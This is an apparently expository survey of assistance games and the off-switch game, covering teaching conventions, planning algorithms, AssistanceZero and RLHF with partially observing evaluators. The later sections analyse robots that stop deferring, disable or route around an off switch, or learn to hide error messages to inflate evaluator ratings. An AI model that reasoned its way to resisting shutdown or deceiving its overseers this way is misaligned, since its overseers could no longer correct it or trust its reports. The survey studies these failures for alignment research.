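The players can carry out the coordinator's plan without a real coordinator. The robot sees everything the coordinator would see, so if it knows the plan, it can compute the same belief. The person can compute that belief too, so both can work out the instructions themselves. No other pair of policies can do better, because the coordinator could have issued any such pair as a sequence of decision rules and robot actions.

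Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues introduced this method in 2013 for a wider class of team problems. In general, the coordinator's hidden state has to include each player's private history of observations, which grows with time. In an assistance game, the only private information is $\theta$, so the hidden state stays small.

### Two staples or one of each

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a person and a robot who make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what the person made, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person puts weight $\theta$ on paperclips and $1-\theta$ on staples, so $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p+(1-\theta)q$. The robot's prior for $\theta$ is uniform from 0 to 1.

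After the person acts, the robot will learn nothing more, so by the mean-reward result it needs only the mean $m$ of its belief. The expected reward is $90m$ for making 90 paperclips, $90(1-m)$ for making 90 staples, and 50 for making 50 of each, whatever $m$ is. The robot should therefore make 50 of each when $m$ is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose the person acts as if they were alone. Two paperclips are worth $2\theta$ to them, two staples are worth $2(1-\theta)$, and one of each is worth 1. They make two paperclips if $\theta$ is above one half and two staples if it is below. One of each is equally good only when $\theta$ is exactly one half, which has probability zero. A robot that sees two paperclips concludes that $\theta$ is uniform between one half and 1, with a mean of 3/4, and makes 90 paperclips. By symmetry, it makes 90 staples if it sees two staples, so it never makes 50 of each.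 On average, the person's items are worth $2\times\tfrac34=1.5$ and the robot's are worth $90\times\tfrac34=67.5$, for a total of 69.

If the person takes the robot's reply into account, they can use "one of each" to show that they want a mixture:

| The person makes | The robot replies with | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Two staples** | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| **One of each** | 50 of each | 51 |
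| **Two paperclips** | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

The person should choose the row with the largest total. One of each is better than two staples when $92(1-\theta)<51$, or $\theta>41/92$, and better than two paperclips when $\theta<51/92$. So the person makes one of each when $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's best replies stay the same. After seeing one of each, its mean for $\theta$ is exactly one half, and it makes 50 of each. After seeing two staples, its mean is 41/184, about 0.22, and it makes 90 staples.

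At $\theta=0.49$, two staples would be worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples 45.9, a total of 46.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 on their own items and raises the total to 51. The average over all values of $\theta$ is

$$51\cdot\frac{10}{92}+2\int_{51/92}^{1}92\,\theta\,d\theta\approx 5.54+63.73=69.27 .$$

The gain over 69 is only about 0.27, because the person changes their behaviour for just 11% of the possible values of $\theta$. But a robot that knew $\theta$ from the start could average only 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all of the loss from the robot not knowing $\theta$.

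The example also shows why the robot's belief appears in Corollary 1. If the robot already knew that $\theta$ was 0.49, it would make 50 of each whatever it saw, so the person should make two staples for a total of 51.02. In a longer game, a person with the same goal might need to act differently depending on what the robot had already learned.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared teaching with ordinary expert behaviour in a simulated navigation task. A person steered a robot around a grid for half of the steps, and the robot then collected reward from a random starting point. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. The teacher visited other good areas too. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that had watched the teacher collected more reward and estimated the reward function more accurately than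 those that had watched the expert.

### What an action means

In an ordinary POMDP, the problem's definition fixes what each observation is evidence for. A sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by about 5.7, whatever the agent plans to do next. In an assistance game, the robot's belief update is

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b;\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b;\theta')\,b(\theta')},$$

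where the person's policy $\pi_H$ takes the place of the observation function. This policy is part of the solution, not part of the problem's definition. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, emphasise that the update depends on the person's entire policy, and so on what the person would have done if they had wanted something else.

For example, after the person makes two staples, the mean of $\theta$ is 1/4 if they act as if alone, about 0.22 if they teach as described above, and 1/6 if they would make one of each whenever $\theta$ was between one third and two thirds.

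The players could even reverse the signals, so that two staples mean "make paperclips". If both know this, neither can gain by switching alone, and the average total is 68.3, only slightly below the optimum. But if the person uses the normal signals and the robot reads them in reverse, the average total falls to 24.8. A robot that ignored the person and always made 50 of each would get 51.5 with a person who made their own favourite item. The players therefore need a shared convention as well as a shared reward function, and a robot with the wrong convention does worse by observing the person's actions than by ignoring them.

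The coordinator proof assumes that the players agree on a convention before the person sees $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow one policy is "clearly infeasible in reality". The belief about $\theta$ remains a sufficient statistic only if the robot knows the person's policy.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study how a convention could arise without prior agreement. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape, which we can call A, needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A person acting alone always starts with the side for shape A, but is equally happy to start with either position for shape B. If the robot's prior for A is $p$, seeing a block at the side raises it to

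$$\frac{p}{p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

With $p=0.25$, the new probability of A is 0.4. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have assigned B a probability of 1. Whenever $p$ is below one third, a person who wants A cannot get this robot to build it.

The robot can avoid such mistakes by expecting the person to anticipate them. Someone who wants B does better to start on top, because that shows that the goal is B, so someone who starts at the side probably wants A. A robot that reasons this way treats a block at the side as a request for A, whatever its prior was. The argument requires the person to imagine a robot that occasionally chooses at random. With $p=0.25$, a robot that never did so would build the wrong shape for someone who wanted A, whichever block they placed,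 so they would have no reason to prefer the side.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in games they call action-separable, where the reasoning leads to a different action for each goal and the person loses nothing by using it. Computing the policies takes time proportional to $|\Theta|\cdot|A_H|\cdot|A_R|$. The paperclip game is not action-separable, because it has infinitely many goals but only three signals, and because the person gives up a little of their own reward when they make one paperclip and one staple.

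The new convention helps only if people follow it. Someone who wants B but acts as if alone will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then be certain they want A. With $p=0.25$, the simpler robot would have built B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot is at least more responsive, since a person can get either shape from it by choosing the right first block. Their evidence is calculations on the block example, so it doesn't show how often people would choose that block.

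### Planning without listing every decision rule

The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but a very large number of actions. Each action pairs a decision rule with one of $|A_R|$ robot actions. A decision rule assigns one of $|A_H|$ actions to each of $|\Theta|$ goals, so there are $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules. If $\theta$ in the paperclip game could take only the 11 values $0, 0.1, \ldots, 1$, the coordinator would have $3^{11}\times3=531{,}441$ actions.

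Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing the rules by using the fact that the person knows both the world state and $\theta$. Their planner works backwards from the end of the game, considering one robot plan at a time. For each plan, it finds the person's best action separately for each goal. It does not need to compare whole rules, because the person's action under one goal does not affect the plan's value under another.

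Write a plan as $\sigma=(a_R,v)$: the robot does $a_R$ now and follows the plan $v(a_H)$ after seeing the person do $a_H$. Let $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ be the value of this plan in hidden state $s$, which here includes both the world state and $\theta$. The new update is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_{a_H}\sum_{s'}T(s,a_H,a_R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a_H)}(s').$$

The maximum over $a_H$ replaces the search over decision rules. We calculated the thresholds 41/92 and 51/92 with an update of this kind, by taking the robot plan made up of the three replies in the table and finding the largest total for each value of $\theta$. The robot has only 27 plans, because it can give any of three replies to each of three signals.

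Malik and colleagues prove that the update preserves the optimal solution and that the planner has only $|A_R|$ actions to consider at each step. They tested the update on a cooking task in which a person wants one of several recipes, and the person and the robot each add one ingredient at a time. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe problem in about 0.3 seconds. The same idea improved approximate planners, which can handle larger problems.

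The update also works for people who make mistakes. The planner can replace the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighting each by how likely the person is to take it. Malik and colleagues require only that these probabilities depend on how good each action is given the robot's plan. A common choice is to make them proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's value and a larger $\beta$ describes a more reliable person.

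In one version of the task, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, while a soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. In the optimal solution, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for one turn. Waiting would make no sense for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the person doesn't want soup. Robots and simulated people using the optimal solution always made the right dish, while those using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

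These results depend on whether the person teaches. With four recipes and three ingredients, teams whose simulated person taught made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if that person sometimes made mistakes. When the person acted as if alone, the success rate fell to about 70% with a reliable person and about 40% with an unreliable one. Malik and colleagues found some signs in a small pilot study that real people teach, but they describe this evidence as very preliminary.

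### Learning the goal first or while helping

The paperclip game has separate phases for learning and acting. Many methods for learning rewards also separate the two. They collect evidence about the person's goal, settle on an estimate of the reward function, and then optimise it. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that an assistant can do better if it learns and acts at the same time. Their example is a robot baking a pie for someone too busy to say which filling they want. Every filling needs the same pastry, so the robot can make the pastry now and ask about the filling when the person is free. A robot that had to finish learning first couldn't start the pastry until then.

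Like the advisers in the previous section, an assistant that plans both activities together needs to learn only what affects its decisions. If the kitchen contains only apples, the robot doesn't need to know whether the person prefers apples to cherries. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) makes the same point about an assistant that advises people while learning their goals and biases.

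Joint planning is better in principle, since an assistant that can learn and act at any time can always choose to do all its learning first. But it takes more computation, because an assistant with a finished estimate of the goal can use an ordinary MDP planner, while one that is still learning has to solve a POMDP. Shah and colleagues showed that if the person's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best reply to it is a POMDP of this kind, the hidden-goal MDP discussed earlier.

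### A building assistant with more than $10^{400}$ goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only a few possible goals, usually around ten or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and the assistant can't see the plan. Both score 1 for each block either of them correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.

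Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The resulting assistant built almost nothing. Because it didn't know the goal, most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. Even with several improvements, it built only about 7% of the house.

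The AssistanceZero method separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network takes the history of the game and predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The predicted block probabilities approximate the belief about $\theta$, which is far too large to compute exactly. Working with a simulated person on houses it had not seen in training, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

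The choice of simulated person mattered too. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. Models that maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but left houses less complete than the real builders did. The best compromise was a model that combined imitation with planning. An assistant trained with it built about 26% of the house, compared with about 3% for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper.

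In a human study, participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks.

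This is good evidence that an assistant can act on an approximate belief over an enormous set of goals, but it doesn't solve the full assistance game, because the person's policy was fixed while the assistant learned. Laidlaw and colleagues justify using a policy that depends only on the world state and $\theta$ by citing an earlier proof that some optimal policy for the person has this form. But Corollary 1 also lets the person's action depend on the robot's belief, and the paperclip example shows why that can matter. In practice, they found that a model with access to the history predicted people better.

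### Learning a convention over many rounds

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let both players learn. In each of many short rounds, the person sees a goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and replies, and both see the reward. The goal can differ from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins. Neither player needs a prior over goals. The measure of success is assistance regret, the gap between the players' total reward and that of the best fixed pair of policies for the same sequence of goals.

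There are far too many pairs of policies to try them all. Even the paperclip game with 11 values of $\theta$ has $3^{11}\times3^3$ pairs, or nearly five million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu with one entry for each action the person can take. Each entry gives the assistant's reply to that action, and the person picks the best entry for their current goal.

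Adding an entry to a menu helps less when the menu already has more entries. Suppose $\theta$ is uniform and the menu contains only "two paperclips, then 90 paperclips", which is worth 46 on average. Adding "one of each, then 50 of each" raises the average by 14.1. If the menu also contains the matching entry for staples, the same addition raises the average by only 0.27. Functions with this property are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can find a set whose value is at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the maximum.

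Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that their players can reach this fraction of the best average reward in the long run. Their total shortfall from that target grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. The person changes policy only rarely, and the assistant learns from the rewards which reply suits each action, so a convention has time to form. If the players agree on a codebook beforehand, the person can announce each change of policy through a sequence of actions, and the shortfall grows only as about $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the codebook reduces the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds from a tenth to a hundredth. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than $1-1/e$ unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

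The guarantee covers the worst case and can be weak in an easy game. In the paperclip game, 63% of the optimum is about 44, less than the 51.5 a robot can get by ignoring the person. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after every round. Finally, the goals may change between rounds, but not in response to earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that letting later goals depend on what the players have already done limits how well any assistant can learn to help.

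## The off-switch game: when the model of the person is wrong

The building assistant in the previous section learned from the person's corrections. Switching a robot off is a stronger correction, but it works only if the robot leaves the switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would leave the switch alone if it maximises a person's reward without knowing the reward function.

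In the off-switch game, the robot is considering one action, whose value to the person, $U$, is unknown to the robot. The robot moves first. It can act at once for a reward of $U$, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the person, who knows $U$, either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot believes that $U$ is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected reward of 2. A person who never errs will allow the action when it is worth 10 and press the switch when it is worth −10, so deferring has an expected reward of $0.6\times10=6$. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth

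$$0.6\,(1-e)\times10-0.4\,e\times10=6-10e,$$

which is better than acting only while $e$ is below 0.4. If the person tosses a coin, deferring is worth 1, half as much as acting.

For the general case, let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$. The robot's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\},$$

and it should defer when this is positive. Write $G$ for the expected gain $\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]$ and $L$ for the expected loss $\mathbb E[\max(-U,0)]$. With a person who never errs, $\Delta$ is the smaller of $G$ and $L$. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could have either sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the rule that free information never hurts, since the person's decision tells the robot the sign of $U$ before anything happens.

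With a constant error rate $e$, the robot should defer when

$$e<\frac{\min(G,L)}{G+L}.$$

In the example, $G$ is 6 and $L$ is 4, which gives an error threshold of 0.4. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was worth 10, $G$ would be 9.5 and $L$ would be 0.5, and the robot should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. One common model has the person allow the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$, where a larger $\beta$ again means a more reliable person. With $\beta=0.1$, the person errs 27% of the time when $U$ is 10 or −10, but only 0.7% of the time when it is 50 or −50. When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

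$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides were random, like lightning strikes. The first is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the person's choices depend more strongly on $U$. In their example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, both quantities are small. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

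These results assume that asking does not reduce the reward. If asking subtracts 5 from it in the example, acting is better than deferring even to a person who never errs. The results also assume that the robot's belief about $U$ and its model of the person are correct. A designer might try to compensate for possible mistakes by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to defer but reduces the value the robot produces, and that the reduction is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

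### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Suppose the same choice comes up on two days, $U$ stays the same, and the person errs 10% of the time. On the first day, the robot should defer. If the person allows the action, the robot's probability that the action is worth 10 rises from 0.6 to 0.93. On the second day, acting is then worth 8.6 and deferring 8.3, so the robot should act without asking.

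Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a person gives a series of orders, and the robot uses them to estimate the person's goal and decide whether to obey. If the estimate converges to the truth, the robot eventually obeys only the optimal orders. It does better than a blindly obedient robot whenever the person makes mistakes, and the gain is eventually larger for people who make more mistakes.

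Critics see this loss of obedience as a flaw in using uncertainty to keep a robot under control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls it the problem of fully updated deference. The designers want the robot to let them shut it down on the grounds that they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But the robot may do better by learning that information from them first. It then has no reason to defer, even if what it has learned is wrong.

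Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is uncertain only about which colour humanity likes best. People's objections to the paperclips can at most change its estimate of that colour, and once it knows the colour, it has no reason to consult them further.

A robot with an accurate model of the person should stop deferring, because overriding a mistaken order then serves the person better than obeying it. But people also want an off switch in case the model is inaccurate, and a robot with a wrong model would ignore the switch because it would also calculate that doing so serves the person better.

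Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knew the reward function exactly might still lack a fact about the world that the person knows. It would then have a reason to defer, but only until it learned the fact itself. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

A designer could also give the robot a wide enough range of possible goals that it rarely becomes certain. This helps if the range includes the goal the designer would otherwise have missed. The two sides can therefore agree on the mathematics of the off-switch game but disagree about its use, because they differ on how likely designers are to leave out something important.

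### A sign error in the reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested the off-switch argument on robots with programming errors. In his example, the goal parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$ to the person, and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows $\theta$ and recommends an action. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot maximises $2+52\theta$ instead.

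The faulty robot expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever it believes about $\theta$. If the person recommends the safe action, the robot treats this as a random slip, because it thinks the risky action is better for either value of $\theta$. When $\theta$ is 1, the true reward is −50. This happens in 5% of cases and subtracts 2.5 from the average reward. The other 95% add at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative.

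An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects a positive reward for continuing. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can recommend the safe action and switch the robot off if it does something else. This earns 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route where nobody can reach the switch, it will take that route and earn −50 again.

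Carey then considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a robot that works properly will shut down and do nothing useful. If the reward exactly equals what the robot expects to get by continuing once the switch is available, the robot has no reason to resist at that point. But it will still avoid reaching that point if avoiding it brings any small benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

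Carey's example shows that the off-switch game's guarantee depends on the whole reward function and prior being right. He chose the numbers to make the failure clear, so the example doesn't show how often such errors would occur or how serious they would be. He recommends a small, separately verified module that can shut the robot down even if the rest of the program is wrong. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module, and Carey leaves open how to provide one.

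### Missing features and wrong error rates

Milli and colleagues studied a milder mistake, in which the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. They write the reward for an action as a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to learn the weights. In one of their examples, three actions have the features $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. With weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, their rewards are $-(\theta_1+\theta_2)$, 0 and $\theta_1+\theta_2$. The middle action is never the single best one, because the third is better if $\theta_1+\theta_2$ is positive, the first is better if it is negative, and all three tie if it is zero.

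Suppose these actions are turning the heating down, leaving it alone and turning it up. The robot will then never follow an order to leave the heating alone. The person may have a good reason for the order, such as not wanting the noisy control to wake the baby. If the robot's model had a feature for noise, with a value of 1 for both adjustments and 0 for leaving the heating alone, a negative weight on that feature would explain the order.

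In simulations with ten actions, robots whose model of the person was missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to at first, but they still did better than the obedient robot and eventually learned to ignore the extra features. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

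A robot can also choose wrongly because it has the wrong error rate for the person. In the ±10 example, a robot that assumes an error rate of 0.45 will act, which has an expected reward of 2. If the true rate is 0.1, it should have deferred, which has an expected reward of 5. Some estimation methods avoid this problem. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot will choose the same actions whatever reliability $\beta$ it assumes if it ignores its prior and uses only the weights that best fit the person's orders. This is because a wrong $\beta$ rescales all the estimated weights by the same factor. If the robot uses its prior, a wrong $\beta$ can still change its actions, since $\beta$ determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

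Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulations, and checks whether each ordered action is the best one under weights fitted to that order alone. If it often isn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should continue to obey. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

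Carey describes an error that such a test would miss. Suppose the robot's program treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always chooses the good one, so the robot predicts the person's choices perfectly and passes the test. When it later acts by itself, it carries out the bad one every time.

### Why more evidence may not correct the mistake

A goal with a prior probability of zero, like the building inspector's in the tiger problem, stays at zero whatever the agent observes. The probability moves towards whichever listed goal fits the evidence best, even if none fits well.

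For example, suppose a robot considers only two possibilities, that an action is always worth 10 or that it is always worth −10, and believes that the person errs 10% of the time. In fact, the person never errs, and the action is worth 10 on 70% of days and −10 on the others, depending on something the robot doesn't model. Each approval multiplies the odds of "always worth 10" by 9, and each refusal divides them by 9. After 70 approvals and 30 refusals, the odds have grown by a factor of $9^{40}$, about $10^{38}$.

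The robot is now almost certain and acts without asking. It expects 10 each time but averages 4, whereas deferring would average 7. Every hundred further decisions would multiply the odds by about $10^{38}$ again.

Someone who looks for the mistake can find it in the evidence. Under the robot's model, about ten of every 100 responses should be refusals, with a standard deviation of three, so 30 refusals would be extremely unlikely. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed possibilities with each other, so the robot needs a separate check of whether any of them fits the evidence. Even then, the check wouldn't show which possibility to add.

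The robot can remain uncertain even when the true goal is on its list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every optimal action for the true goal is also optimal for another goal, then after seeing one of those actions the robot still assigns the true goal a probability below 1, however reliable the person is. If both goals have exactly the same optimal actions, the robot could watch a perfectly reliable person forever without learning which of the two goals the person has.

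### Separating goals from mistakes

Suppose a person approves an action nine times out of ten. The action may be worth 10 and the person errs 10% of the time, or it may be worth −10 and the person errs 90% of the time. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so no number of observations can change the robot's odds between them, even though the robot should act only if the first is true.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is everything that turns the person's goals into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The robot observes only the resulting policy $\pi=p(R)$. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the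 reward function and always produce $\pi$.

Such a planner is an absurd description of a person, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations add very little to that minimum:

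| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| **Always follows $\pi$** | 0 for everything |
| **Takes the action with the highest immediate reward** | 1 for the action $\pi$ chooses, 0 for others |
| **Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward** | −1 for the action $\pi$ chooses, 0 for others |

A realistic account of someone's goals and biases would need a longer program than the absurd explanations, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd ones. It also only slightly favours the realistic account over its reverse, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want, because the reverse needs only a slightly longer program.

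The potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. If the person's behaviour rules out no reward function, the robot can't exclude the possibility that this one is the person's.

The simplicity argument depends on the programming language, since a designer could invent one in which the realistic account was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that reasonable languages won't make it that short. The result also assumes that the robot knows nothing about people except how they behave. In practice, designers add assumptions. For example, Owain Evans and colleagues assumed that people's biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, came from a limited set, and used this to infer biases and preferences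 together.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because observations alone cannot establish them. In the approval example, assuming that people err less than half the time is enough to choose between the two explanations. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share many such assumptions. A designer could try to give these assumptions to a robot, but the robot could not check from behaviour alone whether the designer had chosen well.

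### When the person sees only part of the situation

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the person and the assistant have different information. They show that even if the person is rational and both players want the same outcome, the assistant should sometimes act without asking.

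In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives the following rewards, and not running it gives 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
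|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code has an expected reward of −1, so the person should refuse. On version 2.0, it has an expected reward of 2, so the person should agree. With these choices, the average reward over both versions is 1.

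The pair can do better if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code immediately and defers only when it has the version 2.0 code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The rewards for the four combinations are 3, 0, −1 and 5, which average 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best pair of policies. The assistant can run the version 1.0 code without asking because it does little harm on the wrong computer, but it needs the person's approval for the version 2.0 code, which could crash the computer.

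If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one player can share everything they know, or already knows no more than the other, the pair loses nothing by letting the other player decide. An assistant can therefore always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows.

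Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always defer. The person agrees only on version 2.0, and the average reward is 1. If the person sees the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and defer only with code B. The person then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on the other two versions. This avoids the loss of 5 and raises the average reward to 4/3. Always deferring would give 7/6. The plan works only if a request for approval means "I have code B", so the assistant can't also ask about code A.

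Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to those the assistant can send changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. They leave open how often such situations occur in practice. The games last one round, and asking carries no penalty.

Garber and colleagues argue that a reward function may not capture everything a person cares about, so the assistant may be wrong not to defer even though these policies maximise the shared reward. If the person also values keeping control of their computer, the assistant in the first example gains 0.75 on average by sacrificing that control, which the model doesn't include.

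### Learning rewards from evaluators who can't see everything

Developers widely use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs, and the developers fit a reward function to these comparisons and train the model to maximise it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the system did but the learning method assumes they saw everything.

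Let $G$ be the true return of a run and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the return the evaluator expects after seeing part of it. The evaluator's choices depend on $G_{\text{obs}}$, so the method learns to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose an assistant can try to install software and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, failure −3 and skipping the installation 0. The assistant can also hide error messages, which subtracts 1 whether or not the installation succeeds, because the messages might be needed later.

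When evaluators see a successful installation, they assume nothing was hidden. When they see an empty log, they think there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the installation, so they value the run at $0.2\times(-4)=-0.8$.

| | True expected return | Return as evaluators see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Install and show errors** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Install and hide errors** | 0.5 | 2.6 |
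| **Skip the installation** | 0 | −0.8 |

The method therefore trains the assistant to hide errors. It would train the assistant to show them if evaluators thought that an empty log meant a hidden failure more than 75% of the time.

Lang and colleagues prove that such failures involve deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the system makes evaluators overestimate its performance more than they would under the best policy, and it scores better as a result. In overjustification, the system sacrifices true return to reduce how much evaluators underestimate it. For example, an assistant might print a long log that the user doesn't want because evaluators would otherwise suspect that it had done nothing.

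The proof is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true expected return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its expected return as evaluators see it. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which evaluators overestimate its runs and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^+-E^- .$$

Suppose the trained policy maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and compare it with a policy that maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be larger. Either its $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that what happened in a run fully determines what the evaluator sees.

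A better learning method would account for the evaluators' limited view. Lang and colleagues prove that even if the method is given the evaluators' exact beliefs after each observation, the evaluators' comparisons may not determine the return function. If a successful installation looks the same with and without hidden errors, the comparisons depend only on an average of its values in the two cases, weighted by the evaluators' beliefs. A return function that greatly overvalued successful runs with hidden errors could therefore fit every comparison.

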